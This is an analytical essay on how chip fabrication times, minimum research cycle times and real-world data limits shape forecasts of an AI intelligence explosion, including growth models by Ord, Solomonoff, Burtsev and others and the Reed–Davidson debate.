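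Redwood runs language models on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. This tests the design's logic, and Architect Labs found no faults when it first moved the design from simulation to the FPGA. But an FPGA can't reveal faults in the layout that a factory would print. 华尔街见闻's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！* reports the company's projection, based on its FPGA measurements, that Redwood would do 3.4 times as much work per watt as a small Nvidia computer. Engineers can change the specification and have a new, verified version running within 48 hours, unless they need to check the whole chip, which takes as long as the conventional design software needs.

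In November, another start-up presented Frostbite, a new processor architecture that AI agents had designed. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple conventional processor core in tests before fabrication. On the 15 workloads that AI had not tuned, it did 3.83 times as much.

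The large suppliers of design software are automating the same work. Synopsys introduced seven specialised agents in September (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Its rival Cadence offers agents that run hundreds of simulations for each engineer.

Some companies exist to close the loop between AI and chip design. AlphaChip's creators founded one of them, Ricursive Intelligence, which investors valued at $4 billion in its second funding round. Ricursive's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes a language model that the company trained from scratch, a variant of which powers its chip-design system. Such companies need real designs to train their systems on, but 虎嗅网 points out that chip makers keep most of their designs private and may see the newcomers as competitors.

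Even a large gain in productivity may not shorten chip design by the same factor, because companies could use AI to attempt a more complicated chip in the same time instead of finishing the same chip sooner. According to SemiAnalysis, chip complexity grows by about 50% a year and designers' productivity by about 20%. At those rates, the work needed for each new chip grows by 25% a year and doubles in just over three years.

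### A new design and a new manufacturing process

Jalapeño was a new design for an existing process. Its manufacturer, the Taiwanese company TSMC, already knew how to make transistors of that size and had measured millions of them. Making transistors smaller, or building them differently, requires a new process. Design simulators are of little help with that because nobody has yet made the test wafers needed to calibrate them.

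Process engineers have simulators for steps such as etching a trench with electrically charged gas. But these also need measurements, and a small change in one step can cause a defect many steps later. Engineers save time by running only the steps they are studying, or by giving each wafer in a batch slightly different treatment. Eventually they still have to send whole wafers through the full process, and the waiting adds up, as it does with successive animal experiments. Six rounds of four months take two years.

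When TSMC moved from 5 to 3 nanometres, each experiment on a complete wafer took longer. SemiAnalysis reports that a 5-nanometre wafer took about three months to make and a 3-nanometre wafer much longer, because it went through many more steps. The factory normally also spends about a year on risk production, making early chips before the process is fully ready. TSMC usually introduces a major new process every two years, but SemiAnalysis notes that it missed that schedule with 3 nanometres. The first 3-nanometre version entered production in late 2022 and a cheaper one followed in 2023.

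New machines can take longer still. Researchers began working on extreme-ultraviolet lithography in the 1980s, but chip makers didn't use it for volume production until 2019. One of the hardest parts was the light source, in which a laser hits drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Engineers spent years making it bright and reliable enough to run in a factory all day. Some of the delay was organisational, since companies were reluctant to pay for a technology that might never work. AI might have found better designs sooner, but it would still have needed to build them and run them long enough to see what wore out.

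Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla want to shorten the physical part of the cycle. Their Terafab project would combine chip manufacturing, packaging and testing in one operation, according to Fortune (2026). Built In's *What Is Elon Musk’s Terafab Project?* describes a first factory in Austin, Texas, that would also make its own masks, so engineers could test a chip, correct the masks and try again without waiting for another company. This could eliminate much of the transport and queueing, but each wafer would still have to pass through every step.

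### What remains when design takes no time

Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design, six to make and package, and three to test. Like most chips in the survey, it then needs a respin, which takes another six months of manufacturing and three of testing.

| Stage (months) | Typical cycle | Instant design | Instant design, no respin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| First fabrication and packaging | 6 | 6 | 6 |
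| First round of testing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Second fabrication and packaging | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Second round of testing | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 42 | 18 | 9 |
| Speed-up | 1× | 2.3× | 4.7× |

Removing all the design time would still leave a year and a half of development. The more valuable goal for more capable AI would then be a design that works the first time, which would halve the remaining time. Getting there is partly a computational problem, since better verification finds more faults before tape-out, but it requires simulators that capture the interactions that now cause respins.

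Nine months is a realistic minimum for the physical step with current factories. Nvidia's Rubin chip taped out in October 2025, and the first systems began shipping to customers about ten months later. A company might save some weeks by paying the factory to prioritize its wafers, because wafers spend part of their time waiting for machines. More intelligence would not make the remaining steps much faster. Ord cites such practical limits as an obstacle to Solomonoff's model, in which computers design ever-faster successors.

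Companies can release chips more often than every nine months by developing several generations at once. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes a second generation "deep in development" and a third taking shape. But this overlap forces engineers to settle much of the second design before they have learned everything they can from the first chip. Instant design would let them finish measuring the first chip before designing the second, so each generation could benefit fully from the last.

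### Progress on chips that already exist

Despite these delays, AI can still improve while running on existing chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. Better software takes effect after about three months, the time needed to train a leading model. Better chip technology takes many months, because factories have to adopt it and print the new chips. Making more chips eventually requires new factories, which take years to build. At three months per cycle, the software loop could run three times during the nine-month physical minimum for a new chip, or six times if the chip needed a respin.

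AI can also get more performance from a chip after it is made. OpenAI reports that for selected parts of one language model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster on the Jalapeño chip than code written by human experts. Shan and colleagues saw the chip's output more than double at some settings in less than two weeks, with no change to the hardware.

New chips raise total computing power slowly even once they start to arrive. If a company replaces a fifth of its chips with ones that are twice as fast, its total capacity grows by only 20%. During the first year of a software intelligence explosion, most newly installed chips would have been designed by people and weaker AI before it began. Those chips would still add computing power, so the total stock would not be completely fixed.

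The delay matters more if software progress runs out. Forethought describes a scenario in which software improves rapidly, makes training about a thousand times more efficient and then slows down. Further acceleration would have to come from better chips and more factories, and would start slowly because these take longer to develop and build. Forethought still considers the chip-technology loop more likely than the software loop to accelerate by itself (about 65% compared with 50%), because past chip research produced large gains for the effort invested. It calls these numbers very rough, and the chip estimate is especially uncertain because those gains came from physical experiments as well as thought.

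## What a minimum cycle time does to growth

A large training run takes weeks and a new chip takes at least nine months to make and test, but the growth equation behind many forecasts of an intelligence explosion leaves out these waits. In that equation, each improvement speeds up research as soon as it exists. Adding a minimum cycle time removes the prediction of infinite growth by a particular date, but growth can still be very fast.

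### The standard equation

Let A stand for AI capability. The standard equation is

dA/dt = k × A^r.

The left side is the speed at which capability grows, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly that speed depends on current capability. If r is 0, capability grows at a constant speed. If r is 1, growth is exponential, so every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

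Suppose r is 2, and capability starts at 1 with k equal to 1 per year. The solution is A = 1/(1 − t), with t in years. The first doubling takes six months, the second three months and the third six weeks. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1, infinitely many doublings fit into one year. Capability passes 1,000 about nine hours before the year ends. Capability becomes infinite at some date for any r above 1, because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the last, so the total time is finite. Mathematicians call this point a singularity.

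The equation comes from economic models of research, in which λ measures how much faster research goes with more researchers and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, more efficient AI means proportionally more researchers, and r equals 1 + λ − β. Capability therefore reaches a singularity if λ is larger than β. Forecasters often use r for the ratio λ/β instead, as in the debate over training runs, but both versions pass 1 at the same point.

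Some of the resulting dates are near. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy with fully automated software research and 5% automation of research in other sectors, and got a singularity within six years. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, the central estimates in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They started with a growth rate that would double capability every 4.5 months if it stayed constant, and capability in the equation reached infinity after 16.65 months. They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast.

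Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite capability. The equation is supposed to fit for a while, possibly through an enormous rise in capability, and then fail as AI approaches some limit. But if the waits in AI development make it fail early, the dates it predicts are a poor guide even to the beginning of an explosion.

### Ord's correction

In the August 2026 paper that drew attention to generation time, Ord replaces the smooth curve with a series of steps. At each step, an AI system helps build a better one, which can contribute only once it exists. Round n adds some amount to capability and takes time T_n.

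If every round takes three months, only four fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so capability after a year is finite, however large the gains. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never take less than some minimum. A singularity needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time, which gives Ord's theorem. Capability reaches a singularity if and only if

- T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … adds up to a finite time, and
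- the gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

Shrinking times alone don't satisfy the first condition. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, they become arbitrarily short, but their sum has no limit. It grows slowly, and a million rounds take about 14 years. Ord imagines a system with this schedule whose capability A is multiplied by 2^A in every round. It grows extremely fast but never reaches a singularity. If round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the sum is finite, and even gains that shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are enough to produce a singularity.

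Capability grows faster when each round of improvement brings a larger gain or takes less time, but only shortening the rounds can make the growth curve vertical. Forecasters usually track doubling time, which combines the two effects. If rounds always take three months but the gains keep growing, the doubling time falls towards zero even though the rounds are no quicker. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would look like the approach to a singularity, but if the pattern continued, capability would still be finite on every future date.

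In the standard equation, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord concludes that in reality such growth would usually not reach one, because generation times are unlikely to become arbitrarily short.

### Solomonoff's shrinking rounds

Ord's example of rounds that shrink fast enough is a simplified version of a calculation by Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers. Suppose AIs take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs run on these computers, so they now work twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year. The third takes half a year, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes four years.

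The original model, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), is less tidy. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, and Solomonoff assumed that doubling the number of computer scientists would cut this to two. A steady budget then buys more artificial scientists each year as computing gets cheaper. If a year's budget could buy the equivalent of the whole human computer-science community at starting prices, the model reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of the budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth 21.51. Spending a hundred times less makes the singularity take less than five times as long to arrive, because growth in the model is so strongly self-reinforcing.

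Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He questioned the assumption that costs would keep falling. Their fall so far had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit.

Ord's version also assumes that everything in a round speeds up along with the researchers, including the manufacture of the faster computers. If making and testing the computers always takes at least nine months, the first two rounds still take two years and one year, but every later round takes nine months. After four years the computers are eight times faster instead of infinitely fast, and their speed then grows about 2.5-fold a year. If research didn't speed up, they would be four times faster after four years.

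### A worked example with a floor

Software rounds can be much shorter. Suppose capability rises 1.5 times in each round, the first round takes six months, and each later round takes 20% less time than the one before. With no minimum, the total time is

6 + 4.8 + 3.84 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30 months,

so capability reaches infinity after two and a half years.

Now suppose no round can take less than a month. After eight reductions, rounds are down to 6 × 0.8^8, or almost exactly one month. That is the ninth round, which ends after 26 months with capability at 38 times its starting level. Capability then rises 1.5 times every month, which is 1.5^12 or about 130 times a year. The table compares other minimums:

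| Shortest possible round | Capability after 30 months | Capability after 36 months | Final growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Infinite | – | – |
| One week | 2,200 | 84 million | 1.4 billion-fold |
| One month | 195 | 2,200 | 130-fold |
| Three months | 26 | 58 | 5-fold |
| Six months | 8 | 11 | 2.25-fold |

Every minimum cycle time in the table removes the singularity, but only the longer ones make growth look anything like ordinary technological progress. It therefore matters far more whether the shortest round takes a week or three months than whether there is a minimum at all.

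The final growth rate depends just as much on the gain per round. If each round takes a month and adds 10%, capability would grow only about threefold a year. This also assumes that the percentage gain stays constant. Ord notes that if each round added a constant amount instead, growth would eventually become linear.

Ord thinks a constant percentage gain per round is plausible for a while, and expects an explosion to pass through several phases. Growth is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. The growth rate then rises as AI shortens the rounds, and growth becomes exponential again, at a higher rate, once the rounds can't get any shorter. Finally, growth levels off as capability approaches some limit. Even an AI industry that ran ten times faster, with no further acceleration, would make a decade of progress each year, which Ord considers dangerous enough.

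Li and colleagues reached a similar result with a smooth curve. They added a fixed delay to the standard equation, so that the amount of AI labour depends on how capable AI was some months ago. They proved that any delay removes the singularity, however short it is and however large r is. With a three-month delay, solving their equation gives these values:

| Time since start | Capability with no delay | Capability with a three-month delay |
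|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 26 | 5 |
| 16.65 months | Infinite | 10 |
| 24 months | – | 50 |
| 36 months | – | 4,700 |

The delay therefore holds capability to ten times its starting level on the date when it would otherwise be infinite, but it postpones enormous growth by only a year or two. Here the gains per cycle keep increasing, so growth stays faster than exponential. In the long run, the number of digits needed to write down the capability doubles about every 6.4 months.

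### Whether more researchers could lower the floor

The standard equation allows any speed of progress with enough researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds.

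Better tools can help more people work at once. For example, an accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at the same time. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology and argues that the tools available at any given time limit how much research effort is useful. For AI research, they include software for coordinating teams of agents. Faster chips can also shorten training runs, whose steps have to happen in order.

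Growth after automation then depends on how quickly these tools improve. If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, the standard result still holds. If they improve more slowly but still faster than the technology as a whole, growth explodes later. If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

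Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with identical knowledge and share complete records of their experiments. That could produce a large jump when AI takes over from human researchers, but there would still be a limit, and Trammell adds that hardly anyone has studied how quickly it could rise. The fixed minimum cycle time in the worked example therefore understates AI's ability to improve its own tools, while a model without a minimum greatly overstates how quickly those tools would arrive.

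### Burtsev's model of testing and delay

A real-world test can do more than make AI developers wait. It may also show that an improvement doesn't work. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates these effects with four quantities:

- The recursive gain, a, is how much an increase in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research.
- The surviving share, χ, is the part of that gain that makes it through evaluation, integration and training into the next system.
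- The hardening rate, σ, is how much harder further progress becomes as capability rises.
- The delay, τ, is the time before an improvement returns as more productive research.

The first three give a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χ × a / σ.

Suppose an improvement could make later research 10% more productive, but only 60% of that benefit survives, leaving 6%. If the same improvement uses up easy ideas and makes further progress 4% harder, R is 6/4, or 1.5. The effect of a small extra improvement grows from one cycle to the next when R is above 1 and fades when R is below 1. AI could still be progressing quickly even when R is below 1, for example because companies were spending more on research.

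The delay doesn't appear in R, so slow testing cannot by itself stop an improvement from amplifying. It limits how fast the amplification can go. If the effect of a small improvement grows at a steady rate s, Burtsev's equation becomes

s + vσ = v × χ × a × e^(−sτ),

where v is the current speed of progress. Rearranging gives

e^(sτ) = v × χ × a / (s + vσ).

When the effect is growing, s is positive, so the right side must be smaller than χ × a / σ, which is R. Taking logarithms gives s < ln R / τ, so the effect grows by less than a factor of R per delay.

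Burtsev uses a half-year delay in the main scenarios. If R is 2, the maximum rate is 0.693/0.5, or about 1.39 per year, which means fourfold annual growth. If R is 4, the maximum rate is 2.77 per year, which means 16-fold annual growth.

| Delay | Maximum growth per year if R = 2 | Maximum growth per year if R = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 256-fold |

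Halving the delay raises the limit as much as squaring R. More money and computing power can bring growth closer to the limit but not past it. If R is 2, the delay is six months and vσ is 1 per year, the effect grows about 1.7-fold a year. Making research ten times faster raises this to 3.2-fold, still below the fourfold limit. With no delay, the same speedup would raise annual growth from 2.7-fold to about 22,000-fold.

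The limit applies only to the effect of a small extra improvement. Capability as a whole can rise faster. In Burtsev's most extreme scenario, AI goes from broad human-level competence to far beyond it in 0.45 years, which is less than the delay. The gains that speed up this transition were already in the pipeline when it began. Without any feedback, the same transition takes 72 years. Burtsev chose the numbers to show how different the outcomes can be, and doesn't present them as predictions.

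Amplification can also end. As AI uses up the improvements available from a particular approach, σ rises and R falls below 1. Earlier gains in capability remain, but new improvements no longer multiply. A new architecture or scientific idea could raise R again and start another burst of rapid progress.

### Three effects of real-world testing

Real-world testing can lengthen the cycle, reduce how much of each gain holds up outside the laboratory, or limit what AI can learn. In the worked example with one-month rounds, final growth is 130-fold a year. If a field test doubles every round to two months, that drops to 11-fold. If rounds still take a month but only half of each gain holds up, capability is multiplied by 1.25 each round and grows about 15-fold a year. With both problems, it grows just under fourfold a year.

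A smaller surviving gain can bring R below 1, which a longer cycle can't do. If a/σ is 1.6 and 80% of the gain survives, R is 1.28 and improvements amplify. If 50% survives, R is 0.8 and they fade. The maintainers who would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed automatic tests were in effect measuring part of χ. But a developer can sometimes recover lost gains by repairing the work, which lengthens the cycle.

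Developers can also accept a smaller gain per round in exchange for shorter rounds. Suppose a one-month round adds 50%, and the field test takes up half of that month. A company that skipped the test could fit in twice as many rounds, but it would progress faster only if each round still added more than about 22%, since 1.22 × 1.22 is roughly 1.5. Skipping tests therefore speeds up progress when simulation already catches most failures. When it doesn't, skipping them can slow progress as well as add safety risks.

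A ceiling differs from both because it limits how far capability can grow, not how fast. Ord lists missing training data as one possible ceiling. Suppose capability can't rise beyond 1,000 times its starting level without new data from the world. In the worked example, AI reaches that level in about 35 months with one-month rounds and 60 months with three-month rounds. After that, progress depends on how quickly AI can collect new data, which may be the slowest cycle.

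### What the models leave out

Companies start new rounds before earlier ones finish. Suppose a model takes six months to build and the company starts a new one every month. It can release a model every month, but a finished model can influence only those that begin after it, so each generation still takes six months. Frequent releases are therefore weak evidence of a short generation time. The delay would be shorter if researchers used early versions of a model while it was still training, but an analysis based on simple rounds can't represent this.

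AI self-improvement also involves many feedback loops that run at very different speeds, from redesigning a scaffold to making a new chip. Li and colleagues note that their proof doesn't cover a system with a second, instantaneous kind of feedback. If fast loops could produce unlimited gains by themselves, the delay in the slow ones wouldn't matter. Ord expects that fast loops would soon stop producing gains, but this is a judgement about AI research and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

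Burtsev extends the model to several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's. Neither could sustain amplification alone, but together they could, because the combined R is 1.1. Measurements from a single laboratory could therefore miss the amplification.

Another simplification is that the minimum round stays the same while AI becomes more capable. Liu and colleagues warn that the cost of validation may rise, and a system that can do more damage might need longer tests. Better simulation would tend to shorten the minimum round.

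Few of the parameters have been measured reliably. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill) argues that the existing data and assumptions are shakier than most people realise. Burtsev has no direct estimates of the recursive gain, the surviving share or the hardening rate. In a July note on a related economic model, two researchers at METR (2026) say the most uncertain link is the effect of more capable models on the speed of algorithmic progress, and they call their own estimates "very loose". They think limits on data, computing or experiments could make an acceleration fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

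Small errors can reverse the answer when r or R is close to 1. Li and colleagues treated λ/β as uncertain and found a 74% chance that it was above 1, which leaves about a one in four chance of no explosion even before adding a delay. That result depends on the range they assumed.

Observers may not be able to tell in time whether improvements are accelerating or steady. Li and colleagues calculated how long this would take, using the version of their model without a delay and assuming that the observer knew the starting rate exactly. If each improvement raised capability by 1%, it took 130 improvements and about 6.6 months, with ten months left before the singularity. If each doubled capability, it took only nine improvements but about 17 months, with less than two months left.

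Generation time should be easier to measure than any of these parameters, because companies know when they start a training run and when they first use the resulting model for research. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report it, with separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

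## Can AI learn what it needs inside a data centre?

The growth models treat AI capability as a single number, but an AI could become much better at training models without becoming any better at running a hospital. People who disagree about takeoff often mean different things by it. They may mean a takeoff in AI research, where AI makes better AI faster and faster; in general ability, where AI soon outperforms people at almost every kind of work; or in effects on the world, where industries, sciences and armies change within months or a few years. AI research could take off inside a data centre while general ability lagged behind, and a very able AI could still need years to change the economy.

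In 2026, two researchers published opposing views on how AI would get from doing AI research to having general ability. Tom Reed, formerly of the policy institute GovAI, thinks AI would have to work in the economy to learn most skills. Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks AI inside a data centre could discover how to learn efficiently, and then learn other work from a few months of recordings.

### Reed's argument for deployment

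Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, expects AI to automate AI research, but doesn't expect it to become superhuman at everything else soon afterwards. The argument has three premises:

- AI becomes good at most tasks only by practising them.
- For most tasks, AI companies have no data to practise on, and often nobody else has either.
- Simulation and AI-written data can't fill the gap.

Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Reed expects an AI improving itself in isolation to keep getting better at its tests without getting much better at the work they represent. If Reed is right, AI will learn most skills through slow and expensive work in the real economy.

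Reed infers from AI's uneven abilities that it needs practice. Models outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but were nowhere near able to practise law. Companies also still add many skills one at a time. Mechanize, which builds reinforcement learning (RL) environments, says an engineer spends a week on each one to correct a single failing in a leading model. Davidson agrees that skills learned through RL don't seem to spread far. But companies would buy separate environments even if each one also improved neighbouring skills a little, so buying them is weak evidence that skills never spread.

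Existing data is limited because most writing about a job isn't a record of anyone doing it. Programming is an exception, because the code that models train on is itself what programmers produce. Reed compares training on writing about other jobs to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Better sample efficiency wouldn't help with a job that has no records of the work, but many jobs have some. Firms keep drafts, emails, designs and sales figures, and an AI company that wants more can pay people to record their work.

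Simulated practice can't show whether an AI is improving at the real task unless there are some real results to compare. As evidence, Reed cites project maintainers who would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed automatic tests. By the same reasoning, only a real restaurant could show whether a new model was better at running restaurants. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes trials of this kind in a real café and shop, where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

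### Knowledge that exists only in markets

Reed also argues that some of the necessary data can't exist before AI is deployed. The idea comes from the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners could not run an economy well. Hayek wrote in 1945 that the knowledge they would need lies scattered among millions of people. Much of it appears only when those people choose what to buy or sell. Nobody knows how many customers will pay £12 for a new kind of sandwich until somebody offers it to them, so a simulator can't supply that number beforehand.

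The journalist Timothy B. Lee applied Hayek's idea to AI in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, 2023). He argues that chess has misled people about superintelligence, because more computing power can always improve a chess program, while most work depends on knowledge. A physics student who reaches the frontier after 20 textbooks won't become superhuman by reading 200, because the other 180 contain little that is new. Going further takes trial and error, such as Thomas Edison's tests of 1,600 materials for the filament of a light bulb. Knowledge of French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket, so Lee expects many specialised AIs rather than one that is best at everything.

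The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book Lee was criticising, replied that a smarter designer could choose designs that work despite uncertainty and so need little testing, just as Lego bricks fit together without anyone measuring them. This way of reducing experiments also came up in biology. It is more promising for machines than for products, because a product can work perfectly and still not appeal to customers.

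Lee later argued, in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, that an accurate simulation requires a lot of real-world data. Robotics supports this, since researchers built their best simulators from scans of real scenes and recordings of real robots. But a few minutes of video of a room is enough for any number of simulated trials in it, so more practice doesn't require proportionally more real data.

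The market argument is sound, but a person opening a restaurant doesn't know what the neighbourhood will order either. To do better than a human owner, an AI only has to learn more from the first few hundred customers, and it could run fifty restaurants at once. AI would still need contact with the market, but the argument doesn't establish whether it would need weeks or decades of it.

### Learning a skill and learning how to learn

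In Forethought's September 2026 essay on data, Davidson accepts that automating the whole economy with today's methods would take a huge amount of data. The proposed solution is a better method of learning, and the argument for it also has three premises:

- An AI that is very good at AI research can use digital tasks to find a learning method about as sample-efficient as a human being.
- Learning methods work well outside the field in which people developed them, even though trained networks usually don't.
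- Such a learner needs only about as much experience of a job as a person does, and people can record that much in a few months.

A trained network contains particular skills, while a learning method is the procedure that produces them. AlphaZero's method produced one network for chess and a separate one for Go. Engineers developed the transformer for text, but it now also handles images, sound and robot control. Davidson finds the human brain especially striking because it evolved for hunting on the savannah but can also learn string theory.

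Davidson sees several ways to reach human-level sample efficiency. Developers could improve training itself, or in-context learning, in which a model learns from the material it is given without any change to its network. They could also have AI turn a little real data into a lot of practice material, or search for an entirely new approach. To check a method, they would develop it on some digital tasks, then test it on very different ones, such as the game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and old government computer systems, as well as on a few real-world tasks.

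Davidson's examples only partly support the argument. AlphaZero's method transferred from chess to Go, but the system had to learn Go from scratch, over millions of new games. The transformer also needed huge collections of images to become good at images. Of these examples, only the brain learns quickly in fields it didn't evolve for, and it evolved in the real world. Reed also objects that researchers in a sealed data centre could not tell which of two learning methods was better without a varied set of real problems. Davidson replies that evolution didn't select people for office work, whereas companies can measure how well a method transfers to new fields and select for that.

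There may also be no single method to find. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in-context learning is already sample-efficient, but only for a limited set of tasks. Karpathy, whose agent tried 700 changes to a training program, expects a major change in how language models learn, and then "three or four or five more", according to Understanding AI.

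Companies could test Davidson's premise before any intelligence explosion. They could choose a learning method based only on its performance on digital tasks, then count the hours of real experience it needs to learn to settle insurance claims or manage a warehouse. If improvements on the digital tasks reduced those hours by a similar factor, the case that such improvements transfer to real work would be much stronger.

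### What 300 years of recordings would contain

Davidson suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras, which would give AI 300 years of experience within four months. The arithmetic is right, since 1,000 people recording for a third of a year would produce about 333 working years. At 40 hours a week, the recordings would total about 690,000 hours, or 79 years of continuous footage.

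Whether that is enough depends on sample efficiency. In a footnote to the essay, Forethought estimates that today's language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever processes. Suppose a person takes a year to learn a job. The recordings would supply about 300 years of experience, which is just enough for an AI that needs 300 times as much as a person, but only 0.3% of what an AI would need at 100,000 times. So the plan would work even with an AI much less efficient than a human, but by this measure sample efficiency would still have to improve by a factor of roughly 300 to 3,000. The real gap is probably smaller, because a model that has already read about accounting starts with some of the knowledge the job requires.

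Recording many people at once captures rare events well. If 1,000 architects were recorded for four months, something that happens once in a 30-year career would appear about 11 times. But the recordings wouldn't show what happened more than four months after a decision. They would include a great many drawings but would not follow any building from the first sketch to later problems such as a leaking roof. Old records could supply some of the later results, where firms had kept them.

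The plan also depends on AI being able to learn what it needs by watching. A recording shows what an expert did, but often not why, or what would have happened if the expert had acted differently. A head-mounted camera doesn't register how hard a mechanic turns a bolt. An AI would also make different mistakes from the people it had watched, so it would still need some supervised practice. Davidson expects AI to learn skills specific to one person's role more slowly, by shadowing that person as an apprentice would.

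In an interview with Transformer, Reed considers a similar plan for TSMC, the chip manufacturer, in which every employee wears a camera, narrates the work and answers the AI's questions. Collecting enough data to begin would take months, the first attempt would fail, and developers would have to work out how to use this new kind of data. Reed expects such delays to add several years to a takeoff. Davidson's four months cover only the recording.

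Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The US government's standard classification lists 867 occupations, so recording 1,000 people in each would mean recording nearly 900,000. Paying each of them an extra $1,000 a month would cost about $3.5 billion. According to Transformer, AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

### Whether firms would share their data

Davidson is less sure that organisations would agree to take part. A firm's competitors may be unable to copy it because they lack its private knowledge, and an AI trained on that knowledge could end up working for them. Companies that sell AI to businesses therefore often promise never to train on their customers' data.

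An AI company could offer owners more than their data are worth to them, and they might still refuse to sell. In Davidson's example, three firms called Bread, Butter and Cheese share $3 a year in profit from sandwiches. If all three sell their data, total profit rises to $9. If only two sell, it rises to $5, but the third firm takes $4 of that because it holds the only data the AI still lacks. When all three sell, at least one of them gets $3 or less, so that firm would do better by refusing. All three would gain by agreeing to sell and split the money, but each has a reason to wait for the others to sell first.

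Davidson thinks exclusive deals are a more likely solution. The AI company would train a version of its model on one firm's data and let only that firm use it. Learning would be slower because firms wouldn't pool what they knew, and employees might resist training their own replacements. Davidson still guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion, because firms that refused would lose business to those that agreed. That reasoning is weaker for hospitals, courts and other organisations with few competitors.

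### The delays Davidson accepts

Davidson expects a lack of data to cause delays within AI research too. These delays may be significant before AI-human parity, the point at which a company would make as much progress with AI alone as with its human researchers alone. Code is plentiful, but there are few records of how good researchers decide what to try.

After parity, AI would lose the benefit of human writing about its field. Today's models understand the transformer because they have read millions of articles, tutorials and programs that explain or use it. If AI invented something equally important, there would be no such collection to learn from. Even if the new method were better than the old one, AI would at first be worse at working with it. AI could write its own explanations and practice problems, but that would take time and computing power. Davidson calls this a paradigm tax.

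Training data would also become harder to improve once AI was better than the people who supply it. OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models to train its AI on. An AI that was better than the bankers would have to produce better examples itself, by thinking for longer or by setting problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Davidson expects this to work, but more slowly than asking an expert.

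Davidson would be surprised if these two effects more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion. On that estimate, a one-year explosion would take up to two years, still far less than the many years of a slow takeoff. The estimate is a judgement rather than the result of a model, and it leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments.

### When a handicap stops acceleration

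Davidson argues that these delays slow every stage of an explosion without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If both stages take 50% longer, they last six months and one and a half months. The second stage still takes a quarter as long as the first.

That is correct if the handicap multiplies the length of every stage by the same number. The table adds a third stage to Davidson's example and compares other kinds of handicap:

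| Handicap | First stage (months) | Second stage (months) | Third stage (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Every stage takes 50% longer | 6 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| Every stage needs two extra months to collect data | 6 | 3 | 2.25 |
| First stage takes 1.5 times as long, and this factor quadruples at each stage | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With two extra months of data collection per stage, the stages still get shorter but never take less than two months. A handicap that grows can cancel the acceleration completely. Here it has to quadruple with each stage, because each stage would otherwise take a quarter as long as the one before. If each stage were only 20% shorter than the last, a handicap that grew by 25% per stage would be enough.

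Davidson expects a constant handicap because every stage beyond human level equally lacks better human data. But other difficulties could grow. People may be able to check the work of an AI slightly better than they are, but be much less able to check the work of one that is far better. Real-world tests may also take longer as AI works on bigger projects.

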